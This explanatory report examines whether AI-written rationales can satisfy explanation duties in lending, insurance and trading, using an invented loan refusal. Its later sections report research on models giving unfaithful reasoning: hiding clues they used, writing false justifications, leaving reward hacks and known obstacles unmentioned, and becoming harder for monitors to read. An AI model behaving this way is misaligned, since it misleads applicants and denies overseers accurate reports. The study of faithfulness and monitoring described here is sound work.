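# Whether an AI system's stated reasoning can substitute for explanation in regulated decisions

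## What an explanation is for in credit, claims and trading decisions

Lenders, insurers and trading firms must explain many of their decisions to the people affected or to regulators. Some of these firms now use large language models, which can write a reason alongside a decision or recommendation. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether that text can serve as the explanation the rules require. It can be convincing even when the stated reason had little to do with the result, or so brief that it tells the reader almost nothing.

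### An invented loan case

The following applicant, her lender and all the figures are inventions. She asks for a personal loan. She earns $4,000 a month and owes $1,840 a month on existing debts, so her debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) is 46%. She paid one bill 60 days late. She has held her current job for eight months. The lender's language model turns her down, and it might give this reason:

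> Existing debts take $1,840 of the applicant's $4,000 monthly income (46%), which leaves little room for another payment. One bill went unpaid for 60 days, which may be a sign that the applicant is already under strain. Eight months in the current job is too short a record to offset either problem. The application is declined mainly because of the debt load, and the late payment and short employment rule out an exception.

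Or it might give this one:

> Declined: debt-to-income 46%

Both texts are stated rationales, meaning reasons that an AI system writes for a decision, whether in its working before the answer, in a summary of that working or in the answer itself. The one-line version is also a terse rationale, meaning one so short that it leaves out factors that may have mattered. If the debt ratio was the only reason for the rejection, the line leaves out nothing that mattered, but neither the applicant nor anyone else can tell from the line whether that is so.

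### Four purposes

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or learn what to change to get a different one. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) mentions that advocates of explanation also want it to support oversight and regulation. For regulated decisions, it is useful to distinguish four purposes: finding errors and contesting them, showing recourse, deterring discrimination, and letting a firm or supervisor assign responsibility.

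The simplest use of an explanation is to help people find errors. Suppose the late bill belonged to a previous tenant at the applicant's address. The long rationale would let her see the mistake and send proof, but with the terse one she would check her debts, find that the 46% figure is right, and give up. Such errors are more likely to go unnoticed with machine-learning credit models, because these use variables that the applicant has never seen. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how a model might reduce twelve months of account activity to average income, how much that income fluctuates, the frequency of overdrafts and the money left after essentials. People whose credit history is too thin for a conventional score have the most to gain from this approach, but they also depend most on being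 able to challenge a refusal when one of those variables is wrong.

Recourse means what a person could change to get a different decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving it as a counterfactual: the lender refused you because your income was £30,000, and at £45,000 it would have offered you the loan. Suppose a debt-to-income ratio of 40% would have been enough for the invented applicant. She could reach it by cutting her monthly debt payments by $240, to $1,600, or by raising her monthly income by $600, to $4,600.

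That second route can backfire, as Barocas and colleagues illustrate with the same two facts, income and length of employment. A new job at $4,600 a month brings the ratio down to 40% but also resets her time in the job from eight months to zero. If the system has given weight to time in the job all along, the lender may refuse her again on that ground. Waiting for a raise would have improved both. The terse rationale points her towards the new job but omits the effect on her length of employment.

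A person may need one explanation to contest a decision and a different one to plan for the next. Barocas and colleagues contrast counterfactuals with principal reasons, the main factors behind an adverse credit decision, which US law requires the creditor to state. Principal reasons justify the decision by telling the applicant what counted against her, largely regardless of whether she can change it. A counterfactual identifies the change that would have reversed the decision, which may involve a minor factor that is easy to fix. An applicant who receives only the counterfactual might never learn which factor hurt her most.

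Firms also keep some explanations short on purpose. A learned model can use a very large number of inputs, and a letter listing them all would overwhelm the reader. Enough detailed letters would also reveal the model, which firms want to protect both as a trade secret and against applicants who would game it. But as Barocas and colleagues point out, whoever chooses which factors to disclose gains power over the person who reads them, and a business may use that power for its own ends. So a better objection to the one-line refusal than its shortness is that nobody outside the system knows how that one fact was selected.

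The American duty to give reasons comes from the third purpose, deterring discrimination. In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, the U.S. Congress put the ban on discrimination and the reasons for adverse action in the same section of the law. The Office of Management and Budget, in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 6516* (1976), told President Ford that the bill's purpose was to prohibit discrimination in credit on grounds such as race, religion, national origin and age. Congress also wanted rejected applicants to learn from the reasons. The legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote refers to an "educational benefit" in finding out that, for example, a recent change of job was the problem. Under the U.S. Code (2020), a refused applicant still has a right to a statement of reasons.

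A duty to write reasons deters discrimination indirectly. A loan officer who turns a woman down because of her race has to write down another reason, and an examiner can then look for approved applicants to whom that reason also applied. Suppose the examiner finds a white man whom the lender approved at 46%. If the lender gave the long rationale, the examiner can check whether he too had a late bill and a new job. If he did, the lender would struggle to defend the rejection. If the lender gave the terse rationale, the examiner has little more than a suspicion, because the lender can bring up the late bill afterwards, whether or not it affected the decision.

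Firms seem to care most about explanations as a way to establish responsibility, usually after something has gone wrong. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) lists the questions a bank will eventually face if its AI tool contributed to a loan decision: what the tool reviewed, ignored and assumed, and where human judgment entered. Some firms could not have answered these questions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, found in October 2026 that some had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, those firms then had no clear way to challenge decisions when risks emerged, and governance added later left gaps in accountability.

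Firms and regulators disagree about who should be held responsible. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance with support from the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, found that 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms. The firms' most common answer, at 35%, was to decide responsibility case by case, which requires a good record of each case.

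### Who needs which purpose

A loan applicant who is refused wants to know whether to dispute the decision as an error or wait and apply again. She also cares about protection against discrimination, but she can hardly check for it from her own letter because the evidence is in other people's files.

Unlike a credit applicant, an insurance claimant can change little after a refusal, apart from supplying a missing document, because the storm or the operation has already happened. The claimant needs a ground for contesting the refusal, and so needs to know which term of the policy or which finding of fact the insurer relied on. "Not covered" is of little use because it identifies neither.

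Supervisors look for signs of discrimination across many files, and for a person at the firm who is responsible for the decisions. They are seldom interested in a single file for its own sake. The firm also needs a record of who is responsible, partly to defend itself. It has a commercial reason to find errors too, because it loses business when it wrongly refuses a borrower and may face a default when it wrongly approves one.

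Trading fits the pattern least well. If a model sells a large position at a bad moment, there is no applicant or claimant, so recourse in the sense above does not apply. The explanation is instead for the firm's risk managers and its supervisor, who want to know what the system was responding to, who had authorised it to act and whether anyone could have stopped it.

### Three uses of a language model

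A stated rationale can be evidence of different things, depending on what the language model did. In the invented case, the model could have done any of three jobs, and the applicant could receive the same letter whichever it did.

The language model may make the decision itself, reading the application and returning both a refusal and a reason. Checking whether that reason was the actual basis for the refusal then requires knowing how the model reached its decision, which is hard to determine from outside.

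The language model may instead put another model's score into words. A conventional statistical model calculates the score from the debt ratio, the late payment and the months of employment, and the lender refuses everyone below a cut-off. The language model receives the score, perhaps with a feature attribution (a calculation that assigns each input a share of the score), and turns it into a letter. Nothing the language model wrote affected the refusal. The letter is easier to check in this case, because anyone with access to the scoring model can compare the two. The letter is wrong if it mentions only the debt ratio when the late payment accounted for most of the reduction in the score.

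The language model may instead draft a file for a person to sign. A loan officer reads the draft and makes the decision, so the officer's reasons are the ones that count. Legal 500 describes the credit file as evidence that "someone who understood this borrower made this decision", and a drafting tool cannot supply that evidence. The signature's value depends on how much the officer did before signing. An officer who approves every draft without reading it has left the decision to the model, even if the file suggests otherwise.

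A firm's use of an AI tool can change without anyone deciding that it should. Legal 500 describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool to help enter borrowers' financial statements. The tool starts flagging possible breaches of loan terms, then drafts parts of the credit memo, and eventually the bank's risk ratings change with its output, though nobody has updated the credit policy.

Surveys suggest that few firms let AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) take such decisions alone. The Bank of England and the FCA published a joint survey in October 2026, and 105 firms answered its detailed questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of them had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the coming year for tasks such as executing trades or approving customer outcomes.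 These figures describe the firms that took part, not UK finance as a whole.

A survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, gives a different impression. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 82% already used generative AI for decision-making and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. Part of the gap is probably wording, since "for decision-making" could mean drafting a memo or issuing an automatic refusal. The sponsors also sell AI products to banks. Still, 63% of respondents said they would accept a model with little or no transparency if it performed better, which suggests that many banks may value explanation less than returns.

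### Faithful, plausible, or neither

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reports the factors that drove the decision. Plausibility is the degree to which a rationale convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the lender's model would have approved the applicant at the same 46% debt-to-income ratio if she had paid that one bill on time. Then "Declined: debt-to-income 46%" contains a correct figure and would satisfy most loan officers, but it is unfaithful. The long rationale is better because it includes the bill, although it still puts the debt load first. A longer rationale is not always more faithful, however. If the decision had depended on her postcode, both rationales would be unfaithful, and the long one would be more persuasive.

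Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, warned that convincing but wrong explanations give people unsupported confidence in a model. In their tests of models now well out of date, faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers work on plausibility because users want friendly, readable products, and that this may make explanations less faithful. A lender has much the same incentive, since a letter that sounds reasonable should bring in fewer complaints.

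*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points to evidence that asking a model for an explanation may influence its decision. If that holds for credit, a lender that tests its system without rationales and then turns them on for customers has tested a slightly different system from the one it uses.

None of this requires an account of the model's inner workings. Wachter and colleagues distinguish a system's internal logic from the external facts on which its decision depends, and they argue that all three of their aims can be met without explaining the internal logic. Faithfulness, as used here, also concerns external facts such as the late bill, so it can be tested, at least in part. The lender can remove the late bill from the file, run the application again and see whether the answer changes.

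Outcome statistics, such as error rates, default rates, approval rates by group and reversals on appeal, summarize many decisions together. The invented lender might show that its approved borrowers seldom default, that it approves men and women at similar rates, and that few of its refusals are reversed on appeal. A supervisor can learn things from these figures that no single rationale contains, including signs of discrimination that can't be seen in any one file. But the applicant can't learn from them that the late bill on her record belongs to a previous tenant.

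## How a model's written reasoning is produced and why it gets shorter

The hypothetical applicant can learn that someone else's late bill counted against her only if the bill is mentioned in the text the lender keeps or sends. The lender's software, the language model and the provider (the company that supplies the model) all affect what that text includes, and mention of the bill can be lost at any stage.

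### From the case file to the stored text

The lender's software first turns the case file into a prompt containing the application, the credit report, the lending rules and an instruction to return a decision with a reason. If the software records the late bill only as "one account 60 days late" and leaves out the name on the account, the model cannot show that the bill belonged to a previous tenant, however long it reasons.

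A reasoning model writes text called a chain of thought before it answers. It writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it runs the prompt and everything it has written so far through a stack of calculations. This lets the model use the chain of thought like scratch paper. Once it has written that $1,840 is 46% of $4,000, it can use the 46% without working it out again. Some long problems can't be solved without a chain of thought, because one pass through the stack allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. But each pass also involves a great deal of calculation that the model doesn't write down.

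Developers teach models to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on many tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the training as a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-scoring answer. A chain of thought that leads to the right answer can therefore score well even if no loan officer could follow it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cautions that a chain of thought can look like a complete account of the model's computation, although its contents depend on training pressures.

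The model then writes its answer, which usually contains the reason the lender asked for. The chain of thought is part of the input to this answer, but the answer may omit a late bill that took up half the chain of thought, or add a justification that appeared nowhere in it.

Customers often don't see the chain of thought. OpenAI has hidden it since o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, explains why in *An Alien Mind*. The main reason was to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable to readers, because OpenAI could no longer rely on reasoning trained that way to reveal problems. A lesser reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

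The customer can instead get a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version of the chain of thought. The 2025 developer documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described similar arrangements for their main reasoning models of the time. A business customer could receive a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which its software could send back in later requests but its staff could not read. Three models that OpenAI compared with its own did give access to the full text: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. The terms change from version to version, so a lender has to check them for the model it uses.

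OpenAI gave full reasoning text to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process that text only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An ordinary lender will probably not get better terms than a government evaluator.

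A summary can be accurate and still omit the late bill. "Weighed the applicant's debts and credit history" would be a fair summary of a chain of thought that mentioned the bill three times, but it would be useless to the applicant. If the lender stores only the answer, it won't have the summary either.

Later changes to a conversation can also remove the model's access to the reasoning behind a decision. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, starting with GPT-6.2, released on 17 November 2026, OpenAI's developer interface drops the model's earlier reasoning if the customer's software has edited the conversation, switched to an older model or changed the user account. If a loan officer corrected a typing error in an earlier message and then asked the model why it refused the applicant, the model would answer without the reasoning that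 preceded the refusal. A lender that wants the original reasoning needs to save it when it makes the decision, together with the prompt and the model's version.

### Four causes of a terse rationale

"Declined: debt-to-income 46%" could be short because the case was easy, because the model did most of its reasoning without writing it down, because the provider or a setting shortened the text, or because training favoured brevity. The lender's chance of finding out whether the late bill affected the decision is different in each case.

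If the lending rules require a refusal when the debt ratio is above 40%, a single comparison decides the case and one line can report all the reasoning. But a case can also be easy because every factor supports the same decision. A model may need few words to refuse someone with high debts, a late bill and a new job, and if it mentions only the debt ratio, that is just the factor it happened to write down.

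If the model worked without writing, the late bill affected the calculations behind its answer but did not appear in any version of the text, so the provider has no fuller record to hand over. The lender can learn how the bill affected the answer only by experiment, for instance by running the application again without it. Pachocki writes that models have become much smarter even when they use no written reasoning. Models are probably more likely to work this way on loan files than on hard mathematics, because weighing a debt ratio against a late bill takes few sequential steps.

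A summary shortens a chain of thought that the model has already written. The provider may still have the full text, including the sentence about the late bill, at least for a while, and the lender can try to secure access to it by contract. A customer can also shorten the reasoning itself with an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At a low setting, the model never writes the longer text, so the provider has no fuller version to share. The lender can run the application again at a higher setting, but this produces reasons for a second decision, which may not be the reasons for the first.

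Firms have a financial motive to choose low reasoning settings and concise models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens, including 22% fewer than GPT-6 Astra used on an internal test of professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens. If the provider bills reasoning at that rate, 1,000 reasoning tokens add four cents to the cost of each application, or $40,000 per million applications. A lender can easily afford four cents per loan, but an insurer with millions of small claims has more reason to economise.

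Training for brevity is harder to detect from a single file, because it affects every file. The lender can no longer infer from a short text that the case was simple. If the lender asks for a longer explanation, it may get more sentences that still don't mention the late bill. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can predict relevant facts about its behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* includes models that became less monitorable after training compressed their reasoning.

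Training can also remove particular facts from the text if developers grade the reasoning itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. During a small training run that put direct pressure on the chain of thought, the share of these hacks that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. After discovering that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, it found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

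A lender can sometimes narrow down why the reasoning it sees is short by checking the provider's usage record, if the record gives the number of reasoning tokens. If it shows 900 reasoning tokens but the lender sees only a one-line summary, the detail was lost in summarizing. If it shows almost none, the case may have been easy or the model may have reasoned without writing out its steps, and the lender cannot tell which from the token count.

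### Length and content

OpenAI's December 2025 study is the main evidence that readers can learn more from longer reasoning. It used 13 evaluations with 24 task environments. In each, one model performed a task and a second model, the monitor, had to infer something about what the first had done. In some tests, OpenAI made one change to the task, such as adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could detect its effect on the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the first model had taken or predict a measurable property of its output.

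Models that reasoned longer tended to be more monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought also worked much better than reading only the actions and final answers, so a lender that stores only answers would have a harder time monitoring its model. The study rated most leading models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes and ran each at several levels of effort. A smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computing and loses a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A lender that needs reasons should therefore be wary of buying the largest model and running it at the lowest effort. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model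 only once and measured capability in mathematics, science and coding.

Follow-up questions recovered some of the missing information, especially after brief reasoning. For example, OpenAI asked a model whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Most of the gain depended on giving the monitor the model's new chain of thought as well as its answer. A lender that asks "Did the late bill matter?" and sees only the reply should expect a smaller benefit.

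Length by itself is probably not what helps. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether longer reasoning makes answers more accurate. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same mathematics questions and paired short and long chains of thought that followed the same plan, with the long one at least 1.5 times the length of the short one. They then calculated:

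$$\Delta = \text{accuracy of the longer text} - \text{accuracy of the shorter text}$$

Across 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, shorter texts did better than longer ones by half a percentage point (Δ = −0.005). For one group of DeepSeek models, longer texts did better by 1.9 points. Where longer texts did better, the extra tokens tended to contain checks of the result. Restating or elaborating the same steps made no difference.

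Comparing texts that follow the same plan matters because models write more when they have difficulty with a problem. Without that control, one small model's longer texts looked much less accurate than its shorter ones, but the difference almost disappeared when Wang and Reid compared texts with the same plan. In a second experiment, they rewrote chains of thought into concise and verbose versions with the same content. The verbose versions helped, typically by one to four points, but filler of the same length did not help when the researchers masked all the numbers.

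These results concern accuracy, whereas OpenAI measured what a reader can find out from the reasoning, so they do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that a lender that tests its system only on accuracy could switch to shorter reasoning, see no change in its error rate and fail to notice that the text no longer mentions late bills. Neither OpenAI nor Wang and Reid tested loan applications, insurance claims or trading records, so these studies do not establish how many words a credit refusal needs.

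A short text can also be dense rather than incomplete. The invented lender's model might write "DTI 46 > 40; 1x60d late; job 8m; decline". This is hardly longer than the one-line refusal, yet it includes the debt ratio, the late bill and the short employment. A loan officer could decode it, but many applicants could not. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 warns that on long tasks the model may carry abbreviations and shorthand from its reasoning into its final answer. The guide suggests asking for a self-contained response, which should help with abbreviations but cannot restore a factor that the model never wrote down.

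### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, applies the December 2025 tests with some additions. The score is essentially the product of two rates: how often the monitor detects a behaviour that occurred, and how often it correctly reports that nothing occurred. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% would score 0.72, and one that raised the alarm every time would score zero.

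Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often. At medium effort, a setting a business might well choose, its reasoning was much shorter than Sol's and it scored lower on almost every task.

When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the monitorability gap between Sol and Astra largely closed on three tasks: ordinary work paired with a hidden side task, coding problems with no legitimate solution, and health questions with some of the evidence missing. This supports the explanation that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor because it is shorter. It does not prove that a customer could make Astra as monitorable as Sol by having it write more. OpenAI varied length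 by changing the reasoning effort, so a comparison at equal length may set Astra at high effort against Sol at a lower one.

Brevity explains only some of the results. On a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, Astra remained less monitorable even when it reasoned at length. OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a rationale in its chain of thought that appeared independent of the change. A lender would have the same problem if a late bill influenced its model's decision but the model discussed only income in its written reasoning.

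The final answers provide some evidence in the other direction. On those same health questions, Astra's answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra across the full set of tests, although OpenAI traced part of that advantage to quirks of the tests. This matters to lenders because they often receive only the answer. The chain-of-thought results alone don't show that every text a customer gets from Astra is less informative. However, when the monitor could read everything Astra wrote, it still generally did worse than with Sol. The tasks included coding and health questions, but again no files from lending, claims or trading.

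GPT-6.2 Astra does not appear to have reversed the decline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the overview of OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2, which reports that chain-of-thought monitoring was less reliable for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in some tests. The overview also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. For example, a model assessing a loan application might be unable to open a payslip. If it refuses the applicant for insufficient income without mentioning the payslip, she has no reason to send it again.

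More text can make a reader's judgment worse. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's document doesn't give the number of records or an explanation, so the figures may not carry over to other settings. AISI pointed out that related models may share blind spots, which is a reason for a lender not to have one model check the reasons of another from the same family.

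### Why newer models can write less

On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026), a study of how four parts of a model's development affect monitorability. Its two indirect measures are how capable a model is when it writes no chain of thought and how well it follows instructions about the content or form of its reasoning, which is called controllability. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

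Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, affects how much it can do without writing. Developers measure progress here by perplexity. If a model gives the i-th token of a test text the probability pᵢ, then over N tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the logarithm of perplexity falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token has risen from about 37% to more than 45%. Wang, Low and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, so such a model may decide a loan application before it writes anything.

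The study also found that some changes to a model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside it, improve its ability to reason without writing out the steps. One such change is recurrent depth, in which the model runs the same calculations several times before it chooses a token, so it performs more steps in sequence for each token it writes.

According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the September release, OpenAI had earlier attributed the decline in Astra to greater capability and denied that recurrent depth or direct pressure on the chain of thought had caused it. That account is compatible with the November study, since the architectural changes that mattered there need not have been decisive in Astra. But the study makes it harder to treat shorter reasoning as an unavoidable result of greater capability. Developers could consider the loss of readable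 reasoning when they choose an architecture.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data mainly affected the controllability of the chain of thought. According to *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), controllability rose during reinforcement learning in Astra-class models. Other models also became more controllable when OpenAI trained them on text from a more controllable model. A company that trains a small lending model on a large model's output could therefore pass on this property without knowing it.

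The December study had been more reassuring about reinforcement learning. In two large training runs, OpenAI saw no material loss of monitorability on average. But on certain questions with a hint that gave the answer away, the chain of thought became shorter during training and gave the monitor less information. The model can answer those questions with little writing, so a simple loan refusal resembles them more than it resembles a difficult proof.

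Wang, Low and colleagues call their two measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but conclude that together they point to models becoming harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The measures are imperfect because a model that can decide without writing may still write down its reasons, and one that can follow instructions about its reasoning may not be given any. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

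There is also evidence that control over a model's reasoning can reduce disclosure even when nobody intends to hide anything. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* trained models to adopt harmless-seeming personas, with no training in concealment, and their reasoning became harder to monitor. A lender that customises a model to sound brisk and professional might get the same result by accident. Prompts that asked for transparency made reasoning easier to monitor in these experiments, so the wording of a lender's instructions may affect how much of the late bill's role is recorded in the file.

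## Whether the written reasoning reports what drove the decision

Suppose the invented lender keeps everything its model writes, and the text gives the debt ratio as the reason for the refusal. The lender can't check this against a true account of how the model reached its decision, because nobody has one in readable form. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, treat this as the basic difficulty in studying faithfulness. They use a narrower test instead, adding something to the prompt that influences the model and checking whether the chain of thought describes the influence.

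### The hint test

In the usual version, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A. They then ask again with a clue that favours another option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model still answers A, the clue had no visible effect and the case doesn't count. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. The score is a fraction:

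$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning mentions the clue}}{\text{all switches to the clue's answer}}$$

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, but the best-known results come from a study that Anthropic published in April 2025. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that matched the clues, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic study, models trained this way mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time, and that chains of thought that left the clue out were longer than those that mentioned it. A lender therefore can't take length as a sign of candour.

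Both of those models are now old. In March 2026, Young tested the same six kinds of clue on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including several released only a few months earlier. The models answered 498 questions from two standard test sets, and the clues changed their answers in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the clue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so a lender can't assume that a larger model discloses more and has to test the one it uses.

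Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of clue, and was lowest for clues that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the models' tendency to agree with the user (53.9%). Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a single acknowledgement rate for a model can hide large differences between kinds of hint.

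The most worrying result for lenders in Young's study is that a keyword search found acknowledgement of the clue in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers, which are all that many business customers receive. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. Both figures are rough because a keyword search doesn't distinguish a reason from a passing remark, but the gap is wide.

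Even the judgment that a text "mentions" a clue depends on the method of classification. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For clues that encouraged the model to agree with the user, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The hint test shows that a model can act on a fact and write a fluent justification that omits it. These percentages don't estimate how often that happens in loan refusals, either in general or at a particular lender. The rate could be lower for loans, because a late bill belongs in a loan file and a model has no obvious reason to omit it, whereas a professor's opinion is foreign to an exam question and a model may have learned that a good answer shouldn't rely on it. The rate could also be higher, because exam questions usually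 need some working, while a model can refuse a loan with very little.

### Clues that act without being named

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete chains of thought as unfaithful. A model's calculations combine many influences, and any readable account has to leave some out. The researchers first reproduced the usual result. With three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, the test marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on those that had failed.

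One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the texts that had failed the hint test passed this one, and for one small Llama model the share reached 60%. In another test, researchers train the model to forget a single written step and check whether its answer changes. For the same Llama model, at least half of the texts that the researchers could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

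Zaman and Srivastava also separated the clue's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the clue, c the reasoning written without the clue and cₕ the reasoning written with it, and p the probability that the model gives the clue's answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

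To measure the direct effect, the researchers include the clue in the prompt but supply reasoning written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the clue and supply the reasoning the model wrote when the clue was present. With the professor clue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, although the reasoning never named the professor.

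In the loan example, the late bill might lead the model to write at length about the $1,840 of monthly debts and call them a heavy burden, without mentioning the bill. If the lender pasted those sentences into a file with no late bill and refusal became more likely, that would show that the sentences influence the decision and aren't just an excuse made up afterwards. But the bill belonged to a previous tenant, and the applicant still can't discover that mistake from the letter. An incomplete reason can therefore be as useless as a false one to someone who wants to contest a refusal.

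Sampling a model repeatedly sometimes produced reasoning that mentioned the clue. Zaman and Srivastava sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention it. With the professor clue and 16 samples, the chance was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b-it and below 50% for the two Llama models. When the clue was a piece of metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the right option, extra samples hardly raised the chance for the small models. A lender could run a refused application 16 times and collect the reasons, which might reveal a factor worth testing. But the refusal came from a single run, and a reason from another run may not apply to it.

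This evidence also has weaknesses. The model that judged whether a text mentioned the clue found only 31% of the mentions the researchers found by hand, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Some texts that were counted as failing the hint test may therefore have passed it. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated two of their tests on texts that contained none of the clue's words. Most of the models were small, though the main patterns also appeared in two larger ones, with some exceptions. The objection shows that a text is not worthless just because it omits a clue, but it gives no reason to trust that a text includes every factor a borrower needs to know.

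### Changing one fact in the loan file

A lender doesn't need to plant clues, because its files already contain the facts it cares about. In an input-change test, it changes one fact, runs the case again and sees whether the decision changes. Suppose that a debt ratio of 40% is not enough for the invented lender this time, and that its staff get these results:

| Run | Monthly debts | Debt-to-income | Months in job | Decision |
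|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | $1,840 | 46% | 8 | Refused |
| Lower debts | $1,600 | 40% | 8 | Refused |
| Longer employment | $1,840 | 46% | 36 | Approved |

The late bill stays in the file throughout. "Declined: debt-to-income 46%" now looks like a poor account of the refusal, because a sizeable improvement in the only factor it lists made no difference, while changing a factor it omits brought approval. If the applicant relied on the line, she might spend a year paying off debt to reach 40%, and the lender would refuse her again if her time in the job was still too short for the model to approve her.

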